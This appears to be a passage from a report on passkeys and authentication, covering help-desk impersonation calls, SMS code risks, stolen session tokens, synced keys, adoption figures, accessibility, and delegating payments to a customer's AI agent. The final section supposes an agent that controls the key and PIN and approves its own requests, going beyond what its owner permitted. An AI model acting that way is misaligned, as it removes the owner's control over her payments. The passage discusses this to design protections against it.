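Criminals also call employees while posing as their company's IT support. Heaton (2026), in *The call that comes from your own IT desk*, summarises Google's analysis of one group that does this, ringing employees on their personal phones. The employee's screen shows the real help desk's number, and the caller sends them to a fake login page. Google found that wallets linked to the group held about $10.7 million in Bitcoin from payments made between January and May 2026.

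A passkey would not work on the fake page, but the attack still succeeds if the company's real site also accepts a password and a code, because the caller can ask for those instead. An employee who hangs up and rings the usual number reaches the real help desk, whatever number the first caller displayed.

Codes sent by text message or phone call are a common fallback. They are the only authenticators that Temoshok and colleagues label "restricted". An attacker may persuade the mobile operator to redirect the customer's number, or a malicious app may read the message. An agency that accepts phone codes must offer an alternative, tell users about the risk and plan for when it can no longer accept them. Temoshok and colleagues still allow phone codes because some people have no other option.

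Malicious software is harder to defend against because it attacks after the customer has proved who she is. When she logs in, the site gives her browser a session token, a secret usually stored in a cookie, so she doesn't have to sign a challenge on every page. Anyone who copies the cookie can continue her session. The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft and Extortion* (2026) describes callers who posed as the help desk and stole such tokens to take company data. *The New Generation of Scattered Spider*, from Proof, a company that sells identity checks, warns that some services let anyone with a stolen token remove a trusted device or add a new one.

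Temoshok and colleagues mention an emerging specification for cookies that work only with a key held on the original device. Sites can also ask for a new signature before a payment or a change of device. Neither measure fully protects a computer that an attacker controls, because malicious code could trick the owner into approving a different payment from the one she intended.

### Keys that can be copied

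Apple, Google and other providers copy many passkeys through a cloud service to the owner's other devices, which makes it much easier to recover from a lost phone. It also means that someone who takes over the cloud account may get the owner's passkeys for every site, though not anyone else's.

Temoshok and colleagues require providers to encrypt synced keys and protect access to them with two factors. They allow synced keys at the second of their three security levels but not at the highest, where the key must never leave its hardware. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, half of the organisations using passkeys combined synced keys with keys bound to one device, and most of the others were split almost evenly between the two types. Among organisations that reported technical barriers, 39% worried that synced keys could be exported.

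Some providers let people share passkeys, and the site then can't tell which person logged in. Temoshok and colleagues point out that people also share passwords and codes, and that no login method can stop an owner who is determined to give someone access.

For most customers, a synced passkey is still much better than a password or a voice check. A thief has to break into a well-protected cloud account or steal a device, rather than record a few seconds of speech. A bank might reasonably ask for a device-bound key before very large transfers.

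### How many people use keys

The FIDO Alliance (2026), which promotes passkeys, estimates that people now use five billion of them. The estimate counts keys, not people or logins. The alliance's 2025 Passkey Index, compiled from data supplied by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, gives a better idea of actual use (FIDO Alliance, 2025). Muncaster reports more recent figures from Dashlane, a password manager, for logins between July 2025 and June 2026.

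| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults with a passkey on at least one account (FIDO survey, April 2026) | 75% |
| Adults who use passkeys always or mostly when they can (same survey) | 49% |
| Accounts with a passkey (Passkey Index, 2025) | 36% |
| Logins by passkey (Passkey Index, 2025) | 26% |
| Dashlane users' logins by passkey at Google | 28% |
| Dashlane users' logins by passkey at PayPal | 18% |
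| Dashlane users' logins by passkey at eBay | 8% |

Dashlane's customers care more about passwords than most people do, so the shares for the general public could be lower. Many people with a passkey still log in some other way, and a site that allows other login methods still has their weaknesses.

Workplaces show the same gap. In the FIDO survey, employees at 57% of organisations mostly logged in by methods that a fake site can capture, and at 30% they mostly used passkeys. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reports a later study in which 93% of organisations had started to adopt passkeys but only 13% had deployed them at scale. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that even among people who work in security, 43% still log in to work with a password, although 87% know about passkeys.

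Among organisations that adopted passkeys, 47% reported more confidence in their security, but only 32% reported fewer phishing incidents. Part of the reason may be that so many of them still accept passwords. These figures only partly support the FIDO Alliance's conclusion that organisations got the benefits they wanted from passkeys, chiefly protection against phishing.

Governments are starting to offer passkeys widely. *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the British government's login service is making them available to more than 23 million users. Singapore extended them to Android users of its national identity service, according to *Singapore expands Singpass passkeys to Android users* (Liang, 2026). Few services require them. Muncaster mentions one exception, LY Corporation, which has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan's users.

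### Customers without a suitable device

A voice check works from any phone, including a landline, and doesn't require customers to use a screen, scan a fingertip or remember numbers. Removing it may take away a convenient way to bank for customers who are blind or have a hand tremor. Its removal helps others, such as people who cannot speak or whose accent the system handles badly.

Surveys of passkey use provide little data about the people most at risk of exclusion. The FIDO Alliance interviewed 11,000 consumers online, all adults who regularly log in to websites or apps, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone without a device. Shared devices are a related problem. Among organisations that reported technical barriers, 39% named workplaces such as shops and factories where several people use one computer.

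Temoshok and colleagues require agencies to offer a non-biometric alternative to anyone who would otherwise use a biometric. This is usually a PIN, which helps a person whose fingerprint does not register but not one who cannot type or remember a PIN. They also require one threshold for all groups. A system has to set that threshold strictly enough for the group with the most false matches, and may then reject more genuine users in other groups.

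A customer without a smartphone can use a separate security key, which plugs into a computer or works by touch, but somebody has to pay for it and she needs a computer. Paper recovery codes need no device, but a burglar can read them. Codes sent to a trusted person may suit a customer who depends on a relative, and the manual allows an extra 24 hours for the trusted person to pass them on. A code texted to the customer expires within ten minutes, which could be too short for someone who needs help reading it.

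EPIC's remedy, live or in-person help from staff, covers the widest range of people. It also recreates the help desk problem, in which a caller says that the usual check is impossible and a member of staff wants to be kind. A bank can reduce this problem by agreeing an alternative with the customer in advance, for example at a branch or with a named contact, so that staff do not have to judge an unexpected request under pressure. It should not offer the alternative to anyone who calls and asks for it.

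### Software that logs in for its owner

A customer's AI agent will not match her typing template, but cryptographic keys let the bank check what she has permitted instead. She logs in with her passkey and authorises the agent, and the bank gives it an access token, a secret that lets software use certain services for her. Suppose she allows the agent to pay her electricity bill, up to £100, until Friday. The bank can accept that payment even if the agent behaves strangely, reject a payment of £5,000, and send a new challenge to her phone if the agent requests wider permission.

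Temoshok and colleagues discuss access tokens for applications in general, but their main rule also fits agents well. A site must not treat a token as evidence that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after she has left. A payment that needs her personal approval therefore needs a new signature.

This arrangement fails if the agent uses her ordinary login, because the bank cannot tell which actions she chose. If the agent also controls the computer that holds the key and knows the PIN, it can approve requests itself, and the signature shows only that the key was used, not that she approved the request. Keeping the key on a separate phone that the agent cannot operate prevents this.

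The owner can still approve something she should refuse. Temoshok and colleagues describe attackers who send repeated requests until a tired user accepts one. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks for approval twenty times a day could get her into the habit of accepting requests. The bank can help by showing the amount and recipient in each request and asking only when the agent goes beyond what she has already allowed.
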